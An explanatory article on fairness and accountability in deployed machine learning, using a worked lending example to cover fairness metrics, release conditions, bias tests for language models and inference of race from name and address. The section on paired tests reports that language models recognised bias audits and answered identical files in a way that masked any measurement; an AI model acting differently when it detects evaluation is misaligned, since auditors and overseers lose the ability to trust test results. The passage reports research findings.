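# Fairness and accountability to users in deployed machine learning systems

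## What a deployed system is and to whom its operators answer

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Governments and companies use it to help decide who gets credit, housing, welfare, a job or permission to immigrate. Fairness concerns whether these systems work as well for one group of people as for another, and accountability concerns who has to answer when they do not, or when a decision wrongs an individual.

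Both questions become urgent at deployment, when an organisation puts a system to work on real cases. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count a system as deployed once it is in even partial working operation. A bank that tries out a new credit model on one branch's live applications has therefore deployed it, even if the bank calls this a pilot.

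### From model to system

A model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. A hypothetical lender might have a model that takes facts from a loan application (income, debts, past repayments) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. To use the model in lending, the lender also needs a supply of credit records, code that turns those records into inputs, a cut-off probability above which it approves loans, a screen for its loan officers, letters for the people it refuses and staff who deal with complaints. The ML system is the model together with all of these.

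Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. They note that the learned part is commonly only a small piece of the system, and that much of the operational risk comes from the data the model depends on, the configuration, the code between components and whatever acts on the output. Suppose the credit bureau that supplies the lender changes its file format, the field for missed payments arrives empty, and the lender's code reads the empty field as no missed payments. The model has not changed and would pass the same tests as the day before, but the lender now approves people it would have turned down last week, and no error message appears. Naveed and colleagues call failures of this kind silent.

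Lawyers have reached a similar view by different reasoning. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems with a decision often start outside the model, for instance in the purpose someone chose for it or in a bad assumption about its use. They also doubt that the public much wants to study models, since the whole process affects people. An applicant whom the lender turns down will probably want to know whether the lender had the facts right and whether it would have refused someone else in the same position. The model's inner workings can provide at most part of the answer.

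### The parties

A deployed system typically involves four parties. The supplier builds a system or model and offers it to others. The operator uses it in its own work. A user works with it directly, such as a loan officer or someone typing to a chatbot. An affected person is anyone the system helps make decisions about, whether or not they use it.

Legislators use their own terms for these roles, and the terms do not quite match. The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the definitions for the EU's AI Act, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's earlier AI law, contains Colorado's. The new Colorado law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), unless a pending legal challenge from xAI delays it.

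| Party | In the lending example | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | a firm that sells the credit model | provider | developer |
| Operator | the lender | deployer | deployer |
| User | a loan officer | no separate term | no separate term |
| Affected person | an applicant | "affected persons", without a definition | consumer |

The EU text contains a trap. Its own term "operator" is much wider, and takes in providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers.

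A single organisation can hold two of these roles. If the lender builds its own model and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer under the EU definitions. Under Colorado's bill, a company that builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else does not count as a developer. Products based on language models tend to involve more organisations. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for such products, places integrators between the maker of the base model and the deployer. Integrators add the prompts, the document search and the interface. Jurisdictions differ in how they divide legal duties among the organisations in this chain.

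The distinction between users and affected persons matters in practice because a loan officer can see a score and dispute it, while an applicant may not know that the score exists. Even direct users can be unaware that a system is at work. *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, cites a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62% of Facebook users did not realise that the company's software selected what appeared in their feeds.

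### Accountability as a relation

Researchers on algorithms have mostly borrowed their definition of accountability from public administration. It is narrower than the everyday sense, in which "accountable" often means little more than "well behaved". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written to help establish whether European Union officials answer to anyone, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

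When the lender is the actor and a financial regulator is the forum, the lender first reports how it reached its refusals and gives its reasons. The regulator then questions this account, asking whether the records were right and whether the lender would defend the same cut-off for everybody. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgement and may order the lender to reopen cases or pay a fine.

Accountability can fail at the very start, when information about a system is unavailable. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from an outside company and intellectual property rights protected it. They also describe a more mundane failure, "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system don't think to record the choices that a forum will later ask about.

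Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens also requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He deliberately says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries win redress for people without any formal power to punish. The penalty may also come from a different body than the one that asked the questions.

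This narrow definition excludes transparency and consultation. A lender that publishes its approval rates by group is transparent, and a regulator might find the figures useful, but publication alone gives nobody the standing to question the lender about them. Asking community groups for their views before launch is consultation, which happens before the conduct, whereas accountability examines the conduct afterwards. Almost twenty years after Bovens wrote, Chaturvedi and colleagues still find authors treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability.

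User accountability means that those who build and run a system answer to its users and to other people it affects. This fits the definition a little awkwardly, because a refused applicant can demand reasons but can seldom penalize a bank for bad ones. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) still places the applicant inside the forum, because it holds that anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always qualifies and may demand an explanation. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) reserves the forum for regulators and adds the public as a third party, with courts often acting as arbiter when people contest a harm.

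The two views differ little in practice, since under either one the person who asks an operator for an answer may be separate from the body that can compel it. Under Colorado's bill, for example, a consumer who suffers an adverse outcome, such as the denial of a loan, can ask for a human to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule. Operators can narrow this gap themselves by setting up an appeals office with the power to overturn decisions.

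### The lender's 10,000 applicants

Suppose the lender tests its model and cut-off on 10,000 applications before release, and knows whether each applicant would repay. (No real lender knows this, because the people it turns down never get a loan to repay.) The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.

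| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 5,760 | 984 |
| Would repay, and the lender refuses | 640 | 216 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 320 | 24 |
| Would default, and the lender refuses | 1,280 | 776 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, meaning approvals of people who would repay and refusals of people who would not. In group A, 5,760 approvals and 1,280 refusals are right, or 7,040 of 8,000 decisions. In group B, 984 approvals and 776 refusals are right, or 1,760 of 2,000. Accuracy is therefore 88% in both groups. A lender that checked only accuracy would find no problem, even if it checked each group separately.

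But among the people who would repay, the lender refuses 640 of 6,400 in group A, which is 10%, and 216 of 1,200 in group B, which is 18%. The overall error rate is 12% in both groups, but loans to people who default make up a third of the errors in group A and only a tenth in group B. The rest are refusals of people who would have repaid. If the lender had approved creditworthy applicants in group B at the same rate as in group A, 96 more of them would have got loans.

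Four rates describe the difference more exactly. Each is a simple fraction of the counts above.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of a group that receives the favourable decision | 6,080 / 8,000 = 76% | 1,008 / 2,000 = 50.4% |
| True positive rate | among people who merit the favourable decision, the share who receive it | 5,760 / 6,400 = 90% | 984 / 1,200 = 82% |
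| False positive rate | among people who do not merit the favourable decision, the share who receive it | 320 / 1,600 = 20% | 24 / 800 = 3% |
| Predictive value | among people who receive the favourable decision, the share who merit it | 5,760 / 6,080 = 94.7% | 984 / 1,008 = 97.6% |

"Positive" in these names means approval. Credit analysts often build models to predict default and call default the positive outcome, which swaps the labels. Anyone comparing two sets of figures therefore needs to know which outcome counts as positive in each.

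The lender approves about half of group B's applicants and three-quarters of group A's, a gap of 25.6 percentage points in selection rate. Part of this gap arises because 80% of group A would repay, compared with 60% of group B. If the lender's true and false positive rates in group B matched those in group A, it would approve 62% of group B, leaving a gap of about 14 points. The other 11.6 points come from differences in the lender's error rates between the groups. It approves smaller shares of both creditworthy applicants and likely defaulters in group B than in group A, much as it would if it held group B to a stricter standard.

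The gap in predictive value is in the opposite direction, with approved borrowers in group B repaying slightly more often than those in group A. A regulator who looked only at how existing loans perform might conclude that the model suits group B very well. The lender has to choose before release which of these gaps should count, and it generally cannot close all of them at once when repayment differs between groups.

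### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is nonetheless widely used. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, one a conference on fairness and accountability, accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers, with a share above 50%. They also give the algebra behind a common criticism, that maximising accuracy amounts to assuming false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

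That is rarely true for a lender. Suppose a default costs it four times as much as missing a good loan. If the model's probabilities match what really happens, the lender does best to approve only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, whereas maximizing accuracy would set the cut-off at 50%. If missing a good loan costs one unit, the model's errors in the test cost the lender 0.24 units per applicant in group A and 0.16 in group B, so the model works better for the lender in group B. This calculation leaves out the harm to creditworthy people in group B who are refused loans.

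An accuracy figure can also go out of date. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. Jobs, prices and applicants change afterwards. If the true positive rate in group B fell from 82% to 76% and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall from 88% to 87.3%, a drop that few people would investigate.

Accountability also depends on whether anyone can find and correct a mistake. A lender discovers a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but has no similar way to discover that it wrongly refused someone. In real life, the 856 creditworthy applicants whom the lender turns down in the test would go elsewhere or go without a loan. *Transparency and Accountability* treats mistakes as unavoidable with learned models and therefore advises operators to staff a process for complaints and appeals. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that deployments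 of language models routinely lack a defined way to correct mistakes, and that many also lack a named party who answers for the system and a record of how it produced a given output.

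## Setting release conditions and choosing a fairness measure

A release condition is a test result that a system must reach before its operator releases it. It is best to write the conditions before anyone has seen the results, because the same results usually support more than one conclusion. The lender could truthfully report that approved borrowers in group B repay more often than those in group A, and also that it refuses creditworthy applicants in group B nearly twice as often as those in group A. A team close to launch will be tempted to pick whichever measure the model has already passed.

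The lender starts by listing the possible harms and who bears them. A wrong refusal may leave an applicant without the car they need for a job across town, or push them towards a more expensive loan, while the lender loses only the profit on one loan. A wrong approval costs the lender much of the balance, but it also leaves the borrower facing debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Most later choices follow from this list, since the lender won't set limits on harms it hasn't identified.

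### Checking the prediction target

A model learns from recorded outcomes, and the recorded outcome is often a stand-in for the one that matters. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm did not take race as an input. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

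The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital and compared them with the medical records. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the algorithm predicted cost well. But at the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so a model that predicted spending well ranked them as less needy.

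Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the enrolment line. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to score above it. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have exposed the problem. Most fairness measures also take the recorded outcome as the truth, so choosing the target comes first. The lender's target, "would repay", also has to be defined using recorded data, perhaps as "no payment more than 90 days late in two years". Suppose its collections staff quietly give customers in group A a few extra weeks before recording a default. The same missed payment then counts as a default only in group B, and the model learns that group B is riskier. The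 lender can check for this by recomputing the outcome from the raw payment dates.

### The main fairness measures

Once the lender has a sound target, it can compare the groups. The table uses the selection rate (SR), true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and predictive value (PV) from the earlier test of 10,000 applicants.

| Measure | Requirement | Lender's result (A, then B) |
|---|---|---|
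| Demographic parity | SR(A) = SR(B) | 76%, 50.4% |
| Four-fifths ratio | lower SR ÷ higher SR is at least 0.8 | 50.4 ÷ 76 = 0.66 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B) | 90%, 82% |
| Equalised odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | 90%, 82% and 20%, 3% |
| Predictive parity | PV(A) = PV(B) | 94.7%, 97.6% |
| Calibration by group | in each group, a share s of the people with score s repay | needs individual scores |

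Demographic parity depends only on who gets approved, not on whether they would repay. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B. The four-fifths ratio is a looser version, which Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, traces to a guideline from the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Under that guideline, a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. US credit law does not adopt the rule, but researchers use it as a convention well outside hiring.

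Equal opportunity compares groups only among people who merit approval, while equalised odds also includes people who do not. Predictive parity compares groups among the people who got loans. Calibration applies to the scores behind the decisions. Among applicants whom the model gives an 85% chance of repaying, about 85% should repay in each group. All six measures require the lender to know which group each person belongs to, but many lenders do not record this.

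### Why the measures conflict

The lender falls short on every fairness measure it can compute from the table, and it cannot fix them all. People learned that such measures can conflict from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the score had marked about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of White defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed that both sides could be right, because a score generally cannot have both equal reliability and equal error rates across groups that reoffend at different rates.

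The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, in a group of N people. Good approvals then number N × p × TPR, and bad approvals N × (1 − p) × FPR. The predictive value fixes the proportion between them, because bad approvals divided by good approvals equals (1 − PV) ÷ PV. Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PV)/PV × TPR

Suppose the lender wants both groups to have group A's predictive value of 94.7% and its true positive rate of 90%. A predictive value of 94.7% means one bad loan for every 18 good ones among those approved. In group A, where p is 80%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 4 × 1/18 × 0.9, or 20%. In group B, where p is 60%, it gives 1.5 × 1/18 × 0.9, or 7.5%. Counting applicants gives the same answer for group B. Approving 90% of its 1,200 creditworthy applicants produces 1,080 good loans, and one bad loan for every 18 of those makes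 60 bad loans. That is 7.5% of the 800 applicants who would default. If the lender equalizes predictive values and true positive rates, it must therefore accept unequal false positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, the average score for people who have the outcome is the same across groups, and so is the average for people who do not. All three hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome.

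Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. With equal error rates, the lender would still approve only 62% of group B, as calculated earlier. To match group A's approval rate of 76%, it would need to make 1,520 loans in group B, where only 1,200 people would repay, so at least 320 borrowers would default. It currently has 24 defaults there.

These results do not justify every gap between groups. The lender's false positive rates differ by 17 points, but the formula requires a difference of only 12.5 points when the other two rates are equal. Better prediction also reduces the required difference. At a predictive value of 99% and the same true positive rate, the two false positive rates would be 3.6% and 1.4%. The value of p comes from the lender's records, so if staff record defaults unevenly, part of the conflict comes from the records.

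### Choosing by the cost of each error

The lender cannot equalise everything, so it has to decide which errors matter most, based on the list of harms. A wrong refusal hurts an applicant who did nothing to deserve it and will probably never find out, which suggests equal opportunity as the main measure. A fraud detector's mistakes hurt honest customers whose accounts the bank freezes, so the bank should compare how often it flags honest customers in each group. If staff read a score as a probability and make their own decisions, calibration matters more, because a score of 70% should mean the same for everyone. Where nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, selection rates have the advantage of not depending on them.

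Earlier, a wrong refusal cost the lender one unit and a default cost four, and with those costs the model did better in group B than in group A. Those figures leave out the applicant's own loss from a wrong refusal, which does not appear in the lender's accounts. If that loss is three units, each wrong refusal costs four in total, the same as a default, and the average cost per applicant is 0.48 in both groups. If it is any larger, the average cost is higher in group B.

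The applicant's loss from a wrong refusal also affects the cut-off. If the probabilities are accurate, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is the cost of a default divided by the combined cost of a default and a wrong refusal. Counting only the lender's losses gives the 80% from earlier, and adding the applicant's three units gives 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. Few lenders would go down to 50%, because they would be paying for a benefit that goes to someone else. But a lender that writes down the calculation shows how much weight it gives the people it refuses, and a regulator can challenge that weight.

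### Setting limits and naming who can refuse

A measure becomes a release condition when it has a limit. The limits below are invented, like the lender, but they show the form.

| Condition | Limit set before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate | at most 5 points | 8 points |
| Defaults among approved borrowers, in each group | at most 6% | 5.3% and 2.4% |
| Ratio of selection rates | if below 0.8, a written explanation | 0.66 |
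| Creditworthy applicants in the test, in each group | at least 1,000 | 6,400 and 1,200 |

The model fails the first condition. It also fails the third, and group B's lower repayment rate does not explain why. With equal error rates, the ratio would be 62 ÷ 76, or 0.82, which is above the required minimum.

The last condition is needed because figures for small groups are unreliable. With 1,200 creditworthy applicants in group B, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of a little over 2 points either way. With 100 applicants, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 16. Narla found an extreme case in the COMPAS data, where the test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's gap in error rates was 1.000, the largest possible, but fell to 0.296 when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded. Excluding a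 small group makes the figure more reliable but leaves the operator with no information about how the system treats those people, so the conditions should also state what happens to groups too small to test.

Someone must be able to refuse release, and that person's bonus should not depend on the launch date. The lender might name its head of credit risk. If the model fails, that person can send it back, restrict it to loans where it passed, or sign an exception with reasons. If the chief executive can overrule a refusal, the lender should write that into the release conditions and record each time it happens.

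Actual practice seems far from this. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage ML software, on projects across 23 countries. Ten reported no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one of these said everything happened in internal meetings. Only one participant described using metrics to work out what the requirements should be. Four mentioned that managers or other leaders helped interpret them. Teams often put deadlines, missing features and model performance ahead of fairness. One participant thought a model for Covid-19 data would be fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The lender example, with 88% in both groups, illustrates the same confusion of accuracy with fairness.

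A data science manager gave better examples, describing planning templates that put fairness on the agenda and results broken down by gender, age and region. The sample is small and most of the volunteers came through a LinkedIn call, so the counts do not reliably show how common each practice is. However, the recruitment messages did not mention fairness, which makes it less likely that the volunteers were unusually interested in it. Boufaied and colleagues illustrate the vagueness that developers face with a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. A developer could not test that requirement, and a lender could not really follow it, since lenders mostly assess financial background.

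### Adjusting the cut-off by group

When a model fails a condition, the quickest repair is to keep the model and give each group its own cut-off, which engineers call post-processing. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 80%, and 128 applicants in group B score between 70% and 80%. If their scores average 75% and are accurate, 96 of them would repay and 32 would default. Lowering group B's cut-off to 70% would approve all of them. The true positive rate in group B would rise from 82% to 90%, matching group A, and the predictive value would fall from 97.6% to 95.1%. The selection ratio would improve only to 0.75. By the lender's own accounting, the change adds 128 units of loss from defaults and removes 96 from missed loans, so the lender loses a net 32 units and 96 more people get loans they can repay.

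The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, which separate cut-offs do explicitly. They would do better to find out what information the model lacks about group B's good payers. If fewer of them have borrowed before, a record of rent payments might help.

Even where it is lawful, post-processing doesn't always reduce the gap in selection rates. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing tool in the open-source Fairlearn toolkit, in eight evaluations covering areas that included criminal justice, lending, health and education. Each evaluation combined a dataset with two or three models, making 21 pairs. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs where the gap began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 pairs where it began below 5 points.

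The first figure is probably too pessimistic. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 test records, and the fifth disappeared when the tool chose its cut-offs on data the model had not trained on. The second figure has little evidence behind it, because two of the three bad results come from a single dataset of agricultural loans, in which the "groups" were types of business. The results still support the fairly modest advice to measure the gap before trying to fix it and to test the adjusted system against all the release conditions again.

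One of the lending results shows why the full set matters. A model trained on loans from the company Lending Club flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, but the tool achieved this by raising the share it flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The tool also switched to a different accuracy target, so the fairness constraint may not be responsible for all of the rise. A lender that had set a limit on the ratio alone would have released this system and turned away many borrowers of every income who would have repaid.

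ThresholdOptimizer also makes some decisions partly at random, to hit the required rates exactly. Narla noticed this when identical runs gave different outputs, and fixed the random seed to get the same output each time. An operator can do the same, but would still have to tell some refused applicants that chance had played a part.

### Paired tests for language models

None of these measures fits a chatbot well. Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant built on a large language model, and a customer asks it for help with a budget. There is no approval to count and usually no single correct answer. Testers therefore send the same request twice, changing only a name or some other sign of group membership, and compare the answers.

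In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used real ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to test whether replies changed with the user's name. They replayed only the first message of each conversation under different first names, because a different reply would have changed what the user typed next. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between two replies may be due to chance. The researchers therefore counted how often a pair of replies matched a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor, and subtracted how often a pair reversed it. Another language model rated the pairs, and it agreed well with human raters on gender but less well on race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, though for one older model the rate was above 2% when users asked for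 a story.

OpenAI has since turned the idea into a test before release. According to *GPT-5.6*, its safety report for a family of models from 2026, the company runs more than 600 prompts with typically male and typically female names. It chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, and divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The report gives numerical thresholds for several tests of dangerous biological knowledge. For the fairness test, it compares models but gives no score that would block a model's release, so the test is a measurement without a release condition on the terms used here. OpenAI acknowledges in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* that its original study dealt mainly with English, binary gender and four racial and ethnic groups.

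The newest tests that vary only a person's name have mostly found little difference in models' decisions about people. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference that survived correction for the number of tests. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) varied race and sex in descriptions of patients in pain, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a difference that survived correction either. The choice of model and settings affected the responses far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

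A null result is weak evidence if the test had little power to detect a difference. In their smaller study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, which would be a very large gap in a real hospital. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the method's power by planting biases of known size in their data. The method reliably recovered the large biases but not the small ones in dispute.

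They also found that models can detect when they are being tested. Given four identical files under different names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a check for bias. They did the same when the files differed only in a hobby, so the ties can't be used to measure racial bias. A better design mixes the names among files of varying quality so that no single request looks like a test.

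Other recent studies do find differences, but these studies tend to vary more than the name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions estimates 1% to 3% higher. But the descriptions of the candidate also differed, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added subtle sociocultural markers to anonymised résumés and found that 18 models ranked the groups in broadly similar orders.

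The way a test signals race can reverse its result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit statement across 14.8 million requests for advice. Names produced almost no difference between Black and White users. Dialect and explicit statements often did, and in legal advice from GPT-5.2 some signals appeared to favour Black users while others appeared to favour White users. These differences between signals probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. If the lender tests only with names and finds no difference, it still knows little about how the system treats a customer who writes in African American English.

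Testers can separate the signals by changing them one at a time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swapped the patient's gender and first name together while keeping the symptoms, vital signs and history fixed. It then ran versions that changed only the gender, and versions that changed only the name to another from the same gender and race. If the answer changes in the name-only versions, the patient's gender or race cannot be the cause.

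Re-running an unchanged request is just as important. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of plain repeats, and in 17.9% of repeats about caution with controlled drugs. If swapping the name changes 15% of answers, the lender needs to know whether re-running the same request with the original name changes 14%.

The lender would still have to do this work if it bought a model because of its published bias score. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten audit methods on ten leading models, and the methods largely did not agree on which models were more biased. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that operators should do rigorous evaluations themselves, because they are closer to the people who use the system.

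The test also has to resemble the real task. A clinician who reviewed the triage cases in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that asked models to decide whether to escalate, rejected three of the labels because triage nurses set priorities and do not turn patients away. The lender could test its assistant on a few hundred questions that customers really ask, submitting each one under at least ten names per group and in more than one dialect, and repeating every request unchanged. It might then release the assistant only if changing the name or dialect alters the substance of the advice at most 2 percentage points more often than repeating the same request does.

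## Obtaining data on group membership

The lender's test results so far depend on it knowing whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B. Operators often lack this information, and for some kinds of credit, US law forbids lenders from asking for it. Operators without it must get it elsewhere or estimate it, and any errors in the group data affect every gap they report.

| Source of the data | Accuracy | Privacy cost | US law for car loans and credit cards |
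|---|---|---|---|
| Asking every applicant | best, for those who answer | lender holds a sensitive fact about each person | generally only as a voluntary self-test |
| Linking to official records | good where a match exists | people gave the information for another purpose | unclear, since a lookup may count as asking |
| Outside body that holds the attribute | as good as its records | lower, since the lender sees only totals | depends on how the body got the data |
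| Inference from name and address | weak for individuals, and gaps may be biased | lender holds a guess nobody agreed to | regulators have used it, but lenders may not use it in decisions |
| Separate study sample | good, but imprecise | limited to people in the sample | possible as a self-test |

### Asking applicants

Researchers usually treat a person's own description of their race as the truth, so asking people is the most accurate method for those who reply. In the United States, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, issued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. The ban is meant to prevent discrimination by keeping this information from whoever makes the decision.

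Home loans are the main exception. When someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to ask about their ethnicity, race and sex. If the applicant declines to answer, the lender must note these from the applicant's appearance or surname as far as it can. The records therefore mix applicants' own answers with loan officers' guesses. From January 1, 2028, a rule that the CFPB revised in 2026 will require many lenders to small businesses to collect data about the owners.

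For a car loan or credit card, a lender can generally ask applicants about group membership only as part of a self-test, a voluntary check on its own compliance. It must tell them why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it cannot legally hold an answer or a refusal against them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results privileged if the lender corrects the problems it finds, which broadly means that regulators and people suing the lender cannot demand them. A Federal Reserve Board rule that took effect in 1998 defined self-tests to include surveys of applicants but not reviews of existing loan files, even statistical ones. A lender that guesses race from its old files therefore probably lacks this protection.

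### Records, outside bodies and samples

Some official files record race. North Carolina's voter file, for example, includes voters' self-reported race, while New York's does not give race for individual voters. A lender that matched applicants to a file like North Carolina's would miss those who are not registered to vote, and they may repay at a different rate from registered voters.

An outside body could hold the data on group membership so that the lender never sees it. The lender would send a list of applicants and decisions, and the body would return the approval rate for each group. Totals can still reveal an individual's group. If the lender asks how many people on a list of 2,000 are in group B, then asks again with one person removed, the difference shows whether that person is in group B. The body has to refuse requests like this or add random noise to its answers.

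A survey of past applicants is often more practical. If 800 people replied, 160 of them in group B, the lender could measure its 25.6-point gap in approval rates with a margin of error of about 8 points. But refused applicants may be less willing to reply. If half of the approved applicants reply but only a quarter of the refused ones do, the measured gap falls to about 19 points. The lender knows whom it refused, so it can correct for this by counting each refused respondent twice. This correction doesn't work if refused applicants in group B are less likely to reply than those in group A, because the lender doesn't know which group the non-respondents belong to.

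### Inferring race from name and address

The standard American method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

P(r | s, g) = P(r) × P(s | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

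Here r is the racial group, s the surname and g the neighbourhood. Suppose there are two groups, with 80% of the population in A and 20% in B, and an applicant's surname belongs to 1 in 10,000 people in A and 8 in 10,000 in B. Multiplying each group's share by its surname rate gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for B, so on surname alone the applicant's chance of being in B is 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or 67%. If 2 in 10,000 members of A and 3 in 10,000 members of B live in the applicant's neighbourhood, multiplying again gives 1.6 for A and 4.8 for B, and the chance of being in B rises to 4.8 ÷ 6.4, or 75%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) describes a variant that adds first names in the same way.

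Multiplying like this is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives reasons they often are related. Relatives live near one another, some surnames are more common among wealthy people, and the census category "Asian" combines Indian and Chinese families, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. A lender's applicants may also differ from the general population, so analysts adjust the probabilities to match any known totals. McCartan and colleagues still find the probabilities generally accurate.

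### How labelling errors change the gap

Accurate probabilities do not guarantee an accurate gap. Suppose the lender labels 8,000 applicants A and 2,000 B, but 5% of those labelled A are really B and 20% of those labelled B are really A. That makes 400 errors in each direction. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured approval rates are

- labelled A: 0.95 × 76% + 0.05 × 50.4% = 74.7%
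- labelled B: 0.80 × 50.4% + 0.20 × 76% = 55.5%

The measured gap is 19.2 points, while the true gap is 25.6. Mixing the groups at random narrows the gap between their rates, here multiplying it by 1 − 0.05 − 0.20, or 0.75. A lender that knew its error rates could divide 19.2 by 0.75 to recover the true gap.

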